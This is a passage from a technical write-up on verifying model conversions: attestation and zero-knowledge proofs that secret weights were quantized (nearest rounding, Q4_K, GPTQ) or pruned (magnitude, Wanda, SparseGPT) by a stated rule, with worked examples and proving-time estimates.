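A user checks the signature and compares the signed hash of Q with the hash of the downloaded file. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, Q is what that program produced in that run, regardless of how it rounded the values.

The user still has to trust the chip and the quantizing program, but recomputation can help check the program. If its source code is public and compiles to the same binary everywhere, anyone can rebuild the binary and compare its hash with the attested one, even though they can't reproduce the program's output. Someone still has to read the source code and judge whether it does what it should. Like a matching rebuild, attestation doesn't show that W and C are harmless, because the signature is valid either way.

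A publisher could limit attestation to the step that others can't repeat, which for llama.cpp files is computing the importance matrix. The attestation would tie the matrix to its calibration text, and anyone could recompute the rest of the conversion without trusting a chip. For GPTQ, attestation would have to cover nearly the whole run, because the Hessians are too large to publish conveniently.

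GPTQ and AWQ also usually run on graphics processors, so the attestation has to cover both the graphics processor and the main processor. The available drafts don't provide for this. Sharif includes a hardware statement only in the deployment record, where it identifies the machine that serves Q, not the one that made Q. Tsyrulnikov, in an individual IETF draft from July 2026, defines attested receipts for a model's answers but leaves graphics processors and multi-step pipelines out of scope. A publisher who wants to attest a conversion therefore has to design the record, and could start by having the hardware sign the manifest described above.

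## Zero-knowledge proofs that secret weights were quantized correctly

A company can keep both W and Q secret and still prove that applying the stated conversion to the committed W gives the committed Q. The circuit checks conditions called constraints, which can include additions, multiplications and *lookups*. A lookup shows that a hidden number appears in a public table.

Dividing, rounding and finding a maximum are all awkward in a finite field. But the prover already knows the codes, so the circuit only has to check them, which is much easier than computing them.

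### Rounding as an inequality

A code q is right for a weight w and a scale s if the decoded value lies within half a step of the weight:

**2|w − s·q| ≤ s**

To check that |w − sq| ≤ s/2, the circuit applies a range check to s − 2(w − sq) and s + 2(w − sq). If neither is negative, the inequality holds. A range check splits a number into digits and looks up each digit in a table. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that ezkl, an open-source program that turns neural networks into circuits, uses digits in base 16,384 by default.

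In hundredths, the example block from earlier becomes the integers 21, −70, 33 and 5, with a scale of 10.

| Weight | Code | w − sq | 2\|w − sq\| | At most 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| −70 | −7 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 33 | 3 | 3 | 6 | yes |
| 33 | 4 | −7 | 14 | no |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | yes |
| 5 | 1 | −5 | 10 | yes |

Both codes for the last weight pass, so the tie rule has to be part of the statement. *Range-Arithmetic* (2025), a system for proving a neural network's answers, settles ties by requiring the error to be at least −s/2 and strictly less than s/2. This excludes code 0 here. It rounds every half upward, so 0.5 becomes 1 and −0.5 becomes 0, which is not the rule in either Q8_0 or Q4_K. Rounding ties to the even code takes a small change to the inequality:

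**2|w − s·q| + b ≤ s,  where b is 1 if q is odd and 0 if q is even**

For the tied weight, code 0 gives 10 and passes, while code 1 gives 11 and fails. The check for rounding ties away from zero is similar but uses the sign of w.

A weight exactly half as large as the largest in its block is 3.5 steps from zero, a tie between 3 and 4. This happens often because BF16 has so few distinct values. By a rough calculation, about 3 in 1,000 weights are tied when the weights have a bell-shaped distribution and are quantized in blocks of 32, or about 20 million in a model with 7 billion weights.

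The circuit must also show that q lies between −7 and 7. A lookup in a table of 15 rows does this, and the same table can supply b. Limiting q keeps the product of q and s from wrapping around in the field. In ordinary integer arithmetic the check would be redundant, since a weight no larger than 7s can't be closest to 8s. But if s is 10 and the field works modulo 1009, then 10 × 306 = 3,060, which leaves a remainder of 33, so the code 306 would match the weight 33 with no error.

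Xue and colleagues warn that missing checks of this kind let a prover forge results in deployed systems. But many checks are redundant. Their tool removes a check only if the remaining constraints imply it, and it cut proving time by 33% on average for circuits from two compilers. A quantization circuit repeats the same constraints for hundreds of millions of blocks, so safely removing even one check from every block would save a lot of computation.

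Some recipes choose a smaller scale and *clip* the weights that no longer fit. The circuit then needs an extra hidden number c for the clipped amount:

**w = s·q + e + c,  with 2|e| ≤ s, c ≥ 0 and (7 − q)·c = 0**

The product forces c to be zero unless q is 7, the highest code. A matching term handles the lowest code.

### Fixing the scale

Under the simple rule, 7s is the largest magnitude in the block. To prove this, the circuit shows that no weight's magnitude exceeds 7s and that at least one equals it. Range checks prove the upper limit by showing that 7s − w and 7s + w are never negative for any weight w. To prove the equality, the circuit multiplies all these values together and checks that the product is zero. A product in a field is zero only if one of its factors is, so some weight has magnitude 7s, and the verifier doesn't learn which. In the example, 7s is 70 and the second weight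 is −70, so 7s + w is zero.

Without the upper limit, a prover could set s to 3, which satisfies the equality because 7 × 3 matches the first weight, and clip −70 to −21. The equality is needed to keep the prover from making s arbitrarily large.

The largest magnitude m usually isn't a multiple of 7. The circuit can avoid the division by multiplying the rounding test by 7:

**2|7w − m·q| ≤ m**

### From BF16 weights to an FP16 scale

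The weights enter the circuit as BF16 numbers, each an integer of up to 8 bits times a power of two, so the prover can shift a whole block to a common power of two without rounding. The block in BF16 is 215 × 2⁻¹⁰, −179 × 2⁻⁸, 169 × 2⁻⁹ and 205 × 2⁻¹². Multiplying by 2¹² gives the integers 860, −2864, 1352 and 205, so m is 2864. For the last weight, code 1 gives 2 × |1435 − 2864| = 2858 and passes, while code 0 gives 2870 and fails, so the BF16 version again isn't tied.

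The circuit uses one lookup to turn each BF16 pattern into a sign, an integer and an exponent, and another to get the power of two for the shift. It shifts each block separately to keep the integers small. A single shift for the whole model would not work, because making every possible BF16 value an integer takes up to 261 bits, more than the usual fields can hold. Any weight below one fourteenth of the largest in its block gets code 0 anyway, so the circuit can check that a weight is extremely small and then replace it with zero.

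The served file stores the scale in FP16, which adds one more rounding per block. FP16 changes a number of ordinary size by at most one part in 2¹¹, the figure that Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, uses when proving a secret model's answers. The scale 0.1 becomes 1638 × 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.09998. The prover supplies the integer M and the exponent E of the stored scale, and the circuit checks that M lies between 1024 and 2047 and that

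**2|m − 7·M·2^E| ≤ 7·2^E**

with a tie rule and a special case at powers of two. This costs little, because there is only one scale per block.

The statement being proved must also specify whether the codes are computed from the stored scale or the unrounded one. With the stored scale of 0.09998, a weight of 0.05 is slightly more than half a step from zero and gets code 1, but with the unrounded scale it is halfway between codes 0 and 1. A bit-exact proof of Q8_0, which uses the unrounded scale, must also reproduce each FP32 rounding.

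### Replaying the Q4_K search, or accepting any scale

If the scale and the rule for rounding ties are fixed, only one set of quantized weights Q passes for each set of original weights W, so the proof covers a *function*. A proof of a *relation* accepts several Qs for the same W, and the prover can choose among them. The difference matters most for Q4_K, where the scale comes from a search.

To prove that the weights were quantized with this function, the circuit has to repeat the function's search over 21 step sizes. Each step size takes roughly 15 additions and multiplications per weight, for a total of more than 300, and the circuit must check the FP32 rounding at the end of every operation. Simple nearest rounding needs one check per weight.

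The replay also has to fix the order of every sum and whether the program merges multiplications with additions (contraction), so the environment E becomes part of the circuit. A company that quantized its model on a Mac with llama.cpp's default build generally couldn't prove the result in a circuit that assumes contraction is off.

Fixing every rounding is feasible in principle. *Sable* (2026) does this for the outputs of models with about 30 billion weights, but it doesn't hide the weights.

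Accepting any scale and proving only that each code is the nearest one takes less computation, but it gives the prover too much freedom. If s is 140 in the example, every weight is at most half a step from zero, so four zero codes pass. A prover could set any block in the model to zero this way and still produce a valid proof.

The statement can limit the prover's choice of scale by requiring every weight to fit without clipping and allowing s to exceed its simple value by at most 10%. In the example, s can then be anything from about 9.3 to 11. At 11, the decoded weights are 22, −66, 33 and 0, instead of 20, −70, 30 and 0 at a scale of 10. No decoded weight can be off by more than 5.5, so the prover can't erase the block. But that range contains about 270 FP16 values, and a 7B model has more than 200 million blocks of 32 weights, each with its own scale. Someone might be able to steer a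 model by combining so many small choices.

A stricter relation requires the chosen scale to do at least as well as the simple one. The circuit computes the block's squared error for both and compares them:

| Scale | Codes | Squared error | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (simple rule) | 2, −7, 3, 0 | 35 | yes |
| 10.2 | 2, −7, 3, 0 | 33.08 | yes |
| 11 | 2, −6, 3, 0 | 42 | no |
| 140 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6,455 | no |

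This keeps most of the benefit of a search without replaying the search, but it roughly doubles the number of rounding constraints because the circuit needs both sets of codes. If the recipe uses an importance matrix, the errors are weighted by that matrix, and the statement must include a commitment to it.

A company that keeps Q secret doesn't need to match llama.cpp's output, so it can choose a recipe that is easy to prove. The simple rule gives a proof of a function with the least work. The error comparison is worth the extra work if the simple rule damages the model too much.

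### GPTQ as a matrix equation

GPTQ looks much harder to prove, because each rounding error changes the weights that come after it. But all those changes fit into one equation. Let E now stand for the matrix of errors that remain when GPTQ rounds each adjusted weight. Let T hold the ratios [H⁻¹]ₖⱼ / [H⁻¹]ₖₖ from the update rule, with ones on the diagonal and zeros below it. Rounding weight k subtracts its error times Tₖⱼ from each later weight j, so over a whole row the changes add up to

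**W − Ŵ = E · T**

where Ŵ holds the decoded weights. In the earlier example, GPTQ rounded 0.33 to 0.3, adjusted 0.05 to 0.074 and rounded that to 0.1. The errors are 0.03 and −0.026, and the off-diagonal entry of T is −0.8. The product gives 0.03 and 0.03 × (−0.8) − 0.026 = −0.05, which are exactly the differences 0.33 − 0.3 and 0.05 − 0.1.

The circuit therefore has to check this equation, that every entry of E is at most half a step, and that T is the correct matrix for H. For the last check, the prover supplies T and the circuit checks one matrix product, T·H, which must have only zeros above the diagonal. Only one matrix T with ones on its diagonal and zeros below it meets this condition, so the circuit doesn't need to invert H. In the example, H has 2 on its diagonal and 1.6 elsewhere, and the upper right entry of T·H is 1.6 − 0.8 × 2 = 0.

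Checking a matrix product takes much less work than computing it. To test whether A·B equals C, a verifier can pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. Proof systems use a related method called *sumcheck*. The prover's work in sumcheck grows only in proportion to the size of the matrices, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026).

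Because the entries of T are rounded to fixed-point numbers, T·H is only close to zero above the diagonal, and the circuit must accept a small remainder. With 4,096 columns, GPTQ's usual damping of 1% keeps the largest eigenvalue of H within about 410,000 times the smallest, so some 19 extra fractional bits are enough to offset the magnified rounding errors. The prover can still change a few nearly tied codes by adjusting the last bits of T. If the statement also specifies how to round each adjusted weight, the codes are unique once T is fixed. Ordinary GPTQ software running on a GPU won't produce the same codes, so the company would have to quantize with this fixed-point version from the start.

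The origin of H matters more, because a prover who can commit to any H can obtain almost any T. Suppose a made-up H describes a first input 20 times as strong as the second, with a correlation of 0.9. The off-diagonal entry of T becomes −18, so GPTQ raises the second weight from 0.05 to 0.59 and stores 0.6, and every check passes. A useful proof must therefore show that H comes from a committed calibration text, which requires proving a run of the model over that text.

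### An estimate for 7 billion weights

The figures here are estimates that combine published rates with a constraint count for a circuit nobody has built. For nearest rounding with a fixed scale, each weight needs about nine lookups: two to decode BF16, one for the code range, four for the rounding test and two for the limit on the scale. The prover also has to commit to about 14 numbers per weight, mostly digits for the range checks.

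On a workstation graphics card with 84 GB of memory, Song proved a batch of 16.8 million lookups in 2.04 seconds, and committed to and opened 134 million numbers in 12.49 seconds. At those rates, 63 billion lookups take about 2.1 hours and 98 billion committed numbers take about 2.5 hours, for a total of close to 5 hours.

For comparison, Song also gives a complete proof that the 596 million BF16 weights of Qwen3-0.6B were decoded correctly into integers. The proof uses about 14.5 committed numbers per weight and took 3,624 seconds on a 16 GB gaming card. At that rate, 7 billion weights would take about 12 hours.

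| Statement | Estimated time on one graphics card |
|---|---|
| Nearest rounding with a fixed scale | 5 to 12 hours |
| Any scale that does at least as well as the simple one | 10 to 24 hours |
| Full replay of the Q4_K search | one to three months |
| GPTQ with a given H | 10 to 24 hours |
| Showing that H comes from the calibration text | 2 to 15 hours more |

The replay figure assumes five lookups for each FP32 operation. The GPTQ figure is the roughest because it includes an allowance for committing to H and T, which together have more entries than W. The last row is for running the zkLLM prover on GPTQ's usual 128 passages of 2,048 tokens. Its range is wide because Xia and colleagues measured 47.8 seconds for one such passage on a 7B model but also quote a published figure of 803 seconds for a 13B model.

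Spending hours on a proof is practical here because the company has to prove each conversion only once, whereas it has to prove every answer separately. The blocks are also independent in every method except GPTQ, so a hundred cards could prove nearest rounding in minutes and replay the Q4_K search in a day. Splitting the work makes the proof larger, since about 730 pieces at 1.4 MB each would total roughly 1 GB.

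Committing to W takes little time by comparison. Xia and colleagues list 156 to 554 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, and they measured about 11.5 seconds to open the fixed weights of a 7B model during a fine-tuning proof.

### One commitment, two proofs

The quantization proof fits between a proof of training and the proofs of individual answers, and the verifier joins them by checking that their commitments match. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) joins the proofs for a single model's layers in the same way, by requiring each layer's output commitment to equal the next layer's input commitment. To cheat, a prover would have to break a commitment or at least one of the proofs, and the probabilities of doing so add up to almost zero.

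This works only if both proofs use the same commitment, made to the same numbers in the same order under the same scheme. Current systems use different schemes. Xia and colleagues list the fine-tuning prover VeriLoRA as using commitments over the elliptic curve BLS12-381, and the inference prover DeepProve as using commitments over the curve BN254. Neither prover can directly open the other's commitments.

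An ordinary SHA-256 hash of the checkpoint is a worse starting point. SHA-256 manipulates individual bits, which takes many constraints to express in field arithmetic. By Wang's figure, the circuit needs about 25,000 constraints for every 64 bytes, or 32 BF16 weights, so 7 billion weights need about 5.5 trillion. At Song's commitment rate, this would take about six days, far longer than proving the quantization. Poseidon2, a hash function designed for finite fields, needs only about 6 committed numbers per BF16 weight by Song's figures, or a little over an hour for the whole model. But the advantage shrinks if the hash uses a different prime from the circuit, because the circuit then has to emulate the other field's arithmetic with range checks.

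Wang avoids the problem by keeping SHA-256 outside the circuit. An ordinary program hashes the short algebraic commitment, and the circuit opens only that commitment. A company with secret weights can do this from the beginning by committing to W in the form the quantization proof uses and publishing a hash of the commitment. If it has published only a SHA-256 hash of the weights file, it must either prove that hash or let a trusted auditor compare the file with the new commitment.

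If the two proofs use different large primes, a random sum like the one for reordered rows can check that they use the same weights. The verifier picks a random 128-bit coefficient for each weight, and both proofs compute the sum of each weight times its coefficient. With 7 billion 16-bit weights, the sum stays below 2¹⁷⁷, so it doesn't wrap around in a field of about 255 bits and must be the same integer in both proofs. The circuits also have to range-check the weights, and the prover has to add the same hidden random number to both sums so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

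### The closest published systems

No preprint up to November 2026 appears to prove that post-training quantization was done correctly, although a cryptography archive or a commercial product might contain such a proof. The closest systems use some of the same constraints to prove other claims.

Song comes closest to proving that secret weights were quantized correctly. The proof for Qwen3-0.6B converts each row of secret weights into integers with one power-of-two scale per row. Like the rule 7s = m, it fixes the scale, requiring the finest one that keeps every integer below 2²², so a provider can't covertly quantize a row by choosing a coarser scale. In tests, the verifier rejected all nine kinds of tampering with the weights and scales. But these integers are a copy made for later proofs, and the model that answers users still runs on the BF16 weights. Extending the method to 4-bit codes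 would require the tie rule and the scale rules above, and seems quite feasible.

Other systems' proofs start after quantization. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), each participant quantizes a trained model, commits to the result and proves its accuracy on a test set. The proof does not show that the participant quantized the model correctly.

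*Towards Quantization-Native Zero-Knowledge Verification for INT4 Large Language Model Inference* (Akor, Ahakonye et al.) uses a 16-row table to check that every weight is a legal 4-bit code. It takes the codes as given, for example from GPTQ. The test used a very small layer with 8 inputs and 16 hidden units. The proof took 3.44 seconds, while ezkl took 0.90 seconds with a 128-row table, so a smaller table doesn't guarantee a faster proof.

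*PoGO* (2025) compares weights before and after quantization only by their behaviour. Participants train in 32 bits and make a 4-bit copy, which must also have a lower loss than before on a small test set, so a doctored copy could pass if its loss was low enough.

In a proof of training, a commitment to the integers used inside the proof is not yet a commitment to the BF16 checkpoint that a quantizer would read. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) hides the weights but makes the quantization parameters and lookup tables public so that an auditor can rebuild them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) guarantees that the prover followed the training program, but only to within the tolerances of quantization and approximation.

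## Proving that weights were pruned by the stated rule

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. In *SparseGPT* (2023), Frantar and Alistarh describe the choice as a *mask*, which has a 1 for every weight that stays and a 0 for every weight that goes. If b is the mask bit for the weight w, the pruned weight is

**p = b · w**

Some publishers instead delete whole layers, identified by layer number. This needs no mask, and a proof can treat it as a format conversion that omits the listed tensors. A mask needs its own proof because a cheating pruner could remove the wrong weights, such as those that make a model refuse harmful requests, and still report the right percentage.

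Multiplying weights by the pruning mask can affect the hash. In floating-point, −0.06 × 0 gives −0, which BF16 stores as 8000 in hexadecimal, whereas a plain zero is 0000. Frantar and Alistarh's pseudocode multiplies by the mask, but other programs write plain zeros, so anyone claiming a bit-exact match has to state which method was used.

### Checking a mask

For each original weight w, with pruned value p and mask bit b, the circuit checks that p = b·w and that b(1 − b) = 0, which holds only if b is 0 or 1. It also checks that the mask bits add up to k, the number of weights to keep.

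So far, any k weights could survive. Under *magnitude pruning*, the simplest rule, the k largest do. To prove this, the prover supplies a hidden threshold t, and the circuit checks that every kept weight is at least t in size and every removed weight is at most t. One range check covers both cases:

**(2b − 1)(|w| − t) ≥ 0**

The first factor is 1 for a kept weight and −1 for a removed one. Take the weights 0.70, 0.12, 0.14 and −0.06, with two to keep. In hundredths, and with t = 13, the check gives:

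| Weight | Correct mask | Result | Wrong mask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 | 57 | 1 | 57 |
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −6 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

No other threshold makes the wrong mask pass, because t would have to be at most 12 and at least 14. The circuit doesn't need to check t separately, because any value from 12 to 14 works and the count of two then leaves only one possible mask.

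The circuit can compare the stored bits because, once the sign bit is removed, BF16 bit patterns read as integers sort in the same order as the magnitudes they represent. For example, 0.12 becomes 15,862 and 0.14 becomes 15,887. Magnitude pruning therefore involves no rounding, and anyone who prunes public weights should get the same result in any environment, as long as the recipe includes a rule for breaking ties.

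Ties are common in BF16. Suppose a model's 7 billion weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the publisher prunes the half with the smallest magnitudes. By a rough calculation, about 14 million weights have exactly the threshold magnitude, and without a tie rule the prover can choose which of them to keep. A rule such as "keep the earliest" is easy to add. The circuit multiplies each magnitude by a large constant and adds a bonus that is smaller for later weights. All the resulting numbers differ, so only one mask passes.

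### Four weights at a time, or the whole model

The 2:4 pattern keeps two weights in every group of four adjacent weights in a matrix row. Nvidia's graphics processors can use this pattern to speed up matrix multiplication. Each group has its own threshold and count, so the circuit needs only four small range checks and one short sum per group. The groups are independent, so the prover can split up the work, and if the weights are public, a verifier can check a random sample of groups.

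A global threshold t keeps the k largest weights in the whole model. The proof still needs one comparison per weight, but every part of it must use the same t, and the bits marking kept weights must sum to k across all tensors. A prover who splits the model into pieces can commit to each piece's count and prove that the counts sum to k. Sampling is less useful because it can check only whether the sampled weights are on the correct side of t, while checking that t is right requires a count over the whole file.

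Checking the tie rule also takes more work with a global threshold, because a position among 7 billion weights needs 33 bits, while a position within a group of four needs 2. With the lookup tables assumed earlier for quantization, the circuit would need about three lookups per weight for the 2 of 4 pattern and five for a global threshold, compared with nine for nearest rounding. At the rates Song measured, proving either kind of pruning for 7 billion weights would take roughly two to three hours on one graphics card, though nobody appears to have built such a circuit.

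The name of an N:M sparsity pattern can be ambiguous. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, use N:M to mean at most N nonzero weights in every M, while Frantar and Alistarh use it to mean exactly N zeros. The definitions agree on 2:4, but 1:4 leaves one weight in four under Sun and Liu's definition and three in four under Frantar and Alistarh's.

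### Wanda

Magnitude pruning is the easiest rule to prove, but it can ruin a large language model. When Frantar and Alistarh removed half the weights of Meta's OPT-175B by magnitude, its perplexity rose from 8.35 to about 43,000. The better methods use calibration data. With one of these, their own SparseGPT, the perplexity was 8.21.

Wanda, the method that Sun and colleagues introduced, gives each weight the score

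**score = |w| · ‖x‖**

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the summed squares of the weight's input over the calibration text. It then removes the lowest-scoring weights in each row. If the inputs of the four example weights have norms of 1, 1, 1 and 4, the scores are 0.70, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.24, so −0.06 survives and 0.14 doesn't. For LLaMA 7B with half its weights removed, Sun and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 54.2% on seven tasks with Wanda, 54.9% with SparseGPT and 46.9% with magnitude pruning. The original model scored 60.0%.

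Wanda doesn't change the weights it keeps, so p = b·w still holds, and anyone with both files can see that the pruner only deleted weights. The circuit needs an extra multiplication per weight and can compare squared scores to avoid the square root.

The norms are harder to prove. A prover who could invent them could choose which half of a matrix's columns to delete, so the proof has to derive them from a run over a committed calibration text, as with GPTQ's H. Wanda measures each layer's inputs after pruning the earlier layers, so the statistics in llama.cpp's importance matrix, which come from the unpruned model, would not reproduce Wanda's choices. If the software updates the inputs after pruning each matrix, the prover only has to prove a run of the finished pruned model.

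For public weights, the publisher should release the norms themselves, as with the importance matrix, because a small numerical difference can reverse the order of two close scores. The tie rule matters here too, because Sun and colleagues' code uses PyTorch's default sort, which doesn't guarantee a particular order for equal scores.

### SparseGPT

SparseGPT also changes the weights it keeps. Like GPTQ, it goes through the columns from left to right. When it removes a weight, it adjusts the later weights in the row to compensate. Suppose a row contains the weight 0.12 and, later, the weight 0.14, and their inputs are equally strong with a correlation of 0.8. Removing the first weight then raises the second by 0.8 × 0.12, to 0.236.

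The score of weight k is wₖ²/[H⁻¹]ₖₖ, the error that remains after the best possible adjustment of the later weights. SparseGPT chooses the mask for 128 columns at a time, so adjustments from earlier columns influence later choices.

The equation p = b·w now fails, because 0.236 isn't in the checkpoint. The matrix equation for GPTQ can replace it:

**W − P = E · T**

P holds the pruned weights, and T is the same matrix of ratios as before. E now holds the value each removed weight had when SparseGPT removed it, and zero for each kept weight. In the example, the differences are 0.12 − 0 = 0.12 and 0.14 − 0.236 = −0.096, which match 0.12 and 0.12 × (−0.8). The circuit also checks that E is zero for kept weights and P is zero for removed weights.

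Proving the mask takes a little more work. The circuit already has to check the product T·H, whose diagonal contains exactly the factors 1/[H⁻¹]ₖₖ used in the scores. The scores also use the weights from the start of each group of 128 columns, which the circuit can compute with a second matrix product. As with GPTQ, the proof is worth little unless it also shows that H was computed from the committed text.

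### Which comes first, pruning or quantization

A recipe that includes both pruning and quantization has to state their order. With a scale of 0.1, pruning the example first leaves 0.70 and 0.14, which get the codes 7 and 1. Quantizing first gives the codes 7, 1, 1 and −1, so three weights tie for second-largest magnitude.

| Order | Final codes | Squared error, in hundredths |
|---|---|---|
| Prune, then quantize | 7, 0, 1, 0 | 196 |
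| Quantize, then prune, keeping the earliest tied weight | 7, 1, 0, 0 | 236 |
| Quantize, then prune, keeping the latest tied weight | 7, 0, 0, −1 | 356 |

The definition of magnitude pruning in *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization* (Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) removes only weights strictly below the second-largest magnitude. This gives a fourth answer, in which all four codes survive.

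Harma and colleagues prove that pruning first never causes more error in the weights than the two steps cause separately, while quantizing first can. Their proof assumes magnitude pruning and a scale set by the largest weight in the block. Magnitude pruning always keeps that weight, so the scale doesn't change. Wanda can remove the largest weight if its input is small, so the proof doesn't apply to Wanda. In their tests on LLaMA-2-7B with the 2:4 pattern and 8-bit numbers, perplexity was 9.37 when they pruned first and 14.65 when they quantized first. The two pipelines also used different fine-tuning, so the order may not explain the whole gap.

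Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, tested several methods, including SparseGPT and Wanda, and found that whichever of pruning and quantization does more damage should come last. When they removed only 5% of the weights with SparseGPT and quantized to 4 bits, quantizing first gave a perplexity 49.9 higher than pruning first. At 8 bits, the two orders differed by 0.001. *QP-SNN* (2025), a method for compressing spiking neural networks, quantizes first because rounding after pruning can change which parts of the network matter most.

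The order of pruning and quantization also affects the proof. If pruning comes first, the prover commits to the pruned weights and uses that commitment as the input to the quantization proof. If quantization comes first, a 2 of 4 mask can be even easier to prove. Four codes between −7 and 7 have only 50,625 combinations, so when the four weights share a scale, a public table can list the pruned result for each combination, with ties broken by the stated rule. One lookup then handles four weights. SparseGPT can also prune and quantize in a single pass, in which each rounding affects later pruning choices. This leaves no intermediate file to commit to, so one proof has to cover both steps.

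Quantizing a pruned model can also make its zero weights nonzero. Q4_K decodes a code q as s × q − m, which may never equal zero exactly. With the scale of 0.0687 and minimum of 0.70 from the earlier example, the decoded value closest to zero is about −0.013. A claim that "half the weights are zero" may then be true of the pruned checkpoint but false of the served model.

### Proofs that use sparse models

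Research on zero-knowledge proofs has used pruning mainly to reduce the computing resources needed to prove a model's answers. *TeleSparse* (Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson, 2025) builds circuits with one row for each product of a weight and an input. A zero weight adds nothing to the sum, so the circuit can leave out its row, and Maheri and colleagues prove that this doesn't help a prover cheat. They also rescale neurons to narrow the range of inputs to the activation functions, which makes the lookup tables smaller.

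They tested image classifiers with half of the weights removed, using ezkl without either change as the baseline:

| Model | Memory | Proving time | Accuracy inside the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 139.0 to 56.7 GB | 779 to 358 s | not reported |
| ResNet-20 | 120.2 to 39.8 GB | 564 to 307 s | 67.9% to 67.2% |
| Tiny-ViT, average of 24 parts | 650 to 357 GB | 1,087 to 869 s | 71.4% to 70.7% |

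Pruning alone accounts for much of the savings, cutting memory by 49.5% and proving time by 34.8% for ResNet-20. These models are small. Even Tiny-ViT has only about 5 million weights, so the percentages may not hold for a language model a thousand times larger.

TeleSparse doesn't prove the pruning step. Maheri and colleagues prune the model offline before proving starts, and their verifying key commits to the pruned weights. The proof doesn't link those weights to the original checkpoint. Both pruning methods also adjust the remaining weights, and the rescaling changes weights again, so a proof that started from the checkpoint would have to cover these changes too.

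The size of a TeleSparse circuit also reveals roughly how many weights are zero. Maheri and colleagues suggest hiding this number with dummy constraints, which would slow the proof. A company that also proved its pruning using the constraints above would normally publish k anyway.

An earlier protocol from the company Brevis, published in 2024, also assumes that the weights are already sparse. In *Sparsity-Aware Protocol for ZK-friendly ML Models*, Li, Liang and Dong showed how to make the prover's work for a linear layer grow with the number of nonzero weights instead of the size of the matrix. For a layer of 512 by 1,024 weights with 90% of them zero, they calculated a ninefold saving, or 45-fold if every weight is also −1, 0 or 1. They calculated both figures by counting operations, assuming that a multiplication takes ten times as long as an addition. They did not run a model or measure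 accuracy.

To connect either system to a committed checkpoint, the prover would need a separate pruning proof whose output commitment matches the weights in the inference proof.

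## Fixed-point training proofs and the numbers a served model uses

The quantization and pruning proofs above start from a commitment to the checkpoint W. Ideally, a proof of training would supply that commitment, so that a verifier could trace the model from its training data to the served file. But most proofs of training end with weights stored as scaled integers, while the checkpoint a quantizer reads holds BF16 weights from a GPU run. The two sets of weights usually come from different training runs.

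### Why proofs of training use integers

Each output of a layer is a sum of thousands of products. Because these sums are exact in a finite field, sumcheck can verify millions of them at once by checking a single random combination. Floating-point arithmetic prevents this because a bit-exact proof has to check the rounding after every addition, whereas fixed-point arithmetic can round once per sum, after the last addition.

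In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) compared integer and floating-point proofs for the seven weight matrices in one block of Qwen2.5-14B, for a single token. Proving the integer products took 95 seconds. They estimated that the floating-point version would take almost 34 hours, about 1,300 times as long. The ratio is rough because they extrapolated the floating-point time from eight columns of each matrix and the two figures come from different proof systems. Even if the ratio were 100 times too high, the integer proof would still be about 13 times faster. A few systems do prove floating-point arithmetic directly, and the next section covers them.

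### One training step in integers

Take a model with one weight, 0.1, and one training example, in which the input 0.3 should give the output 0.05. The learning rate is 0.01 and every number has 16 fractional bits, so the scaling factor is 65,536.

1. **Encode.** The weight becomes 6,554, the input 19,661, the target 3,277 and the learning rate 655.
2. **Multiply.** The product of weight and input is 128,858,194, which has 32 fractional bits. A real layer adds up thousands of such products before the next step.
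3. **Rescale.** Dividing by 65,536 gives 1,966 and a remainder of 14,418, which the circuit range-checks. The output is 0.029999 instead of 0.03.
4. **Compute the gradient.** The output is 1,311 units below the target. Multiplying −1,311 by the input and rescaling gives −393, or −0.005997.
5. **Update.** Multiplying −393 by the learning rate and rescaling gives −3.93, which rounds to −4. Subtracting this from the weight gives 6,558, or 0.100067. The exact answer is 0.10006.
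6. **Check for overflow.** The circuit range-checks the new values to show that they are still small integers.

The last check matters because the equations still hold when a number wraps around. With 32-bit integers, a sum of 4,096 products needs about 75 bits, which fits easily in the 255-bit fields that many provers use. Some faster proof systems use 31-bit fields, such as BabyBear. In these fields, a sum of just eight products like the one in step 2 would wrap around, so the prover has to split each value across several field elements.

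### Where the integer run leaves the GPU run

Suppose the learning rate is 0.00033 instead, which makes the exact update about 2 × 10⁻⁶. In the integer version, the learning rate becomes 22, and −393 × 22 / 65,536 is −0.13, which rounds to zero. The weight doesn't change even if the step is repeated a thousand times, although the exact updates would add up to about 0.002.

BF16 has the same problem, but worse. As with merged adapters, a weight near 0.1 doesn't change if the update is smaller than about 0.00024. Training programs therefore usually keep a second copy of the weights, called *master weights*, in FP32. They round this copy to BF16 for the matrix products but apply every update to the FP32 version.

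| Format | Gap between values near 0.1 | Change after 1,000 updates of 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point, 14 fractional bits | 0.00006 | 0 |
| Fixed-point, 16 fractional bits | 0.000015 | 0 |
| Fixed-point, 20 fractional bits | 0.00000095 | 0.0019 |
| BF16 | 0.00049 | 0 |
| FP32 | 0.0000000075 | 0.0020 |

A fixed-point proof could copy this arrangement. It could store the weights with 32 fractional bits, so that an update of 2 × 10⁻⁶ is about 8,590 units, and round a copy to 16 bits for the products. This would add one rounding per weight per step and make the range checks slightly longer.

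More fractional bits bring the integer run closer to the GPU run but don't make them equal. Each rounding changes the gradient a little, the next step starts from slightly different weights, and the differences accumulate. Proofs also replace functions such as the exponential with lookup tables. The resulting model differs from the GPU-trained one, though it may be just as good.

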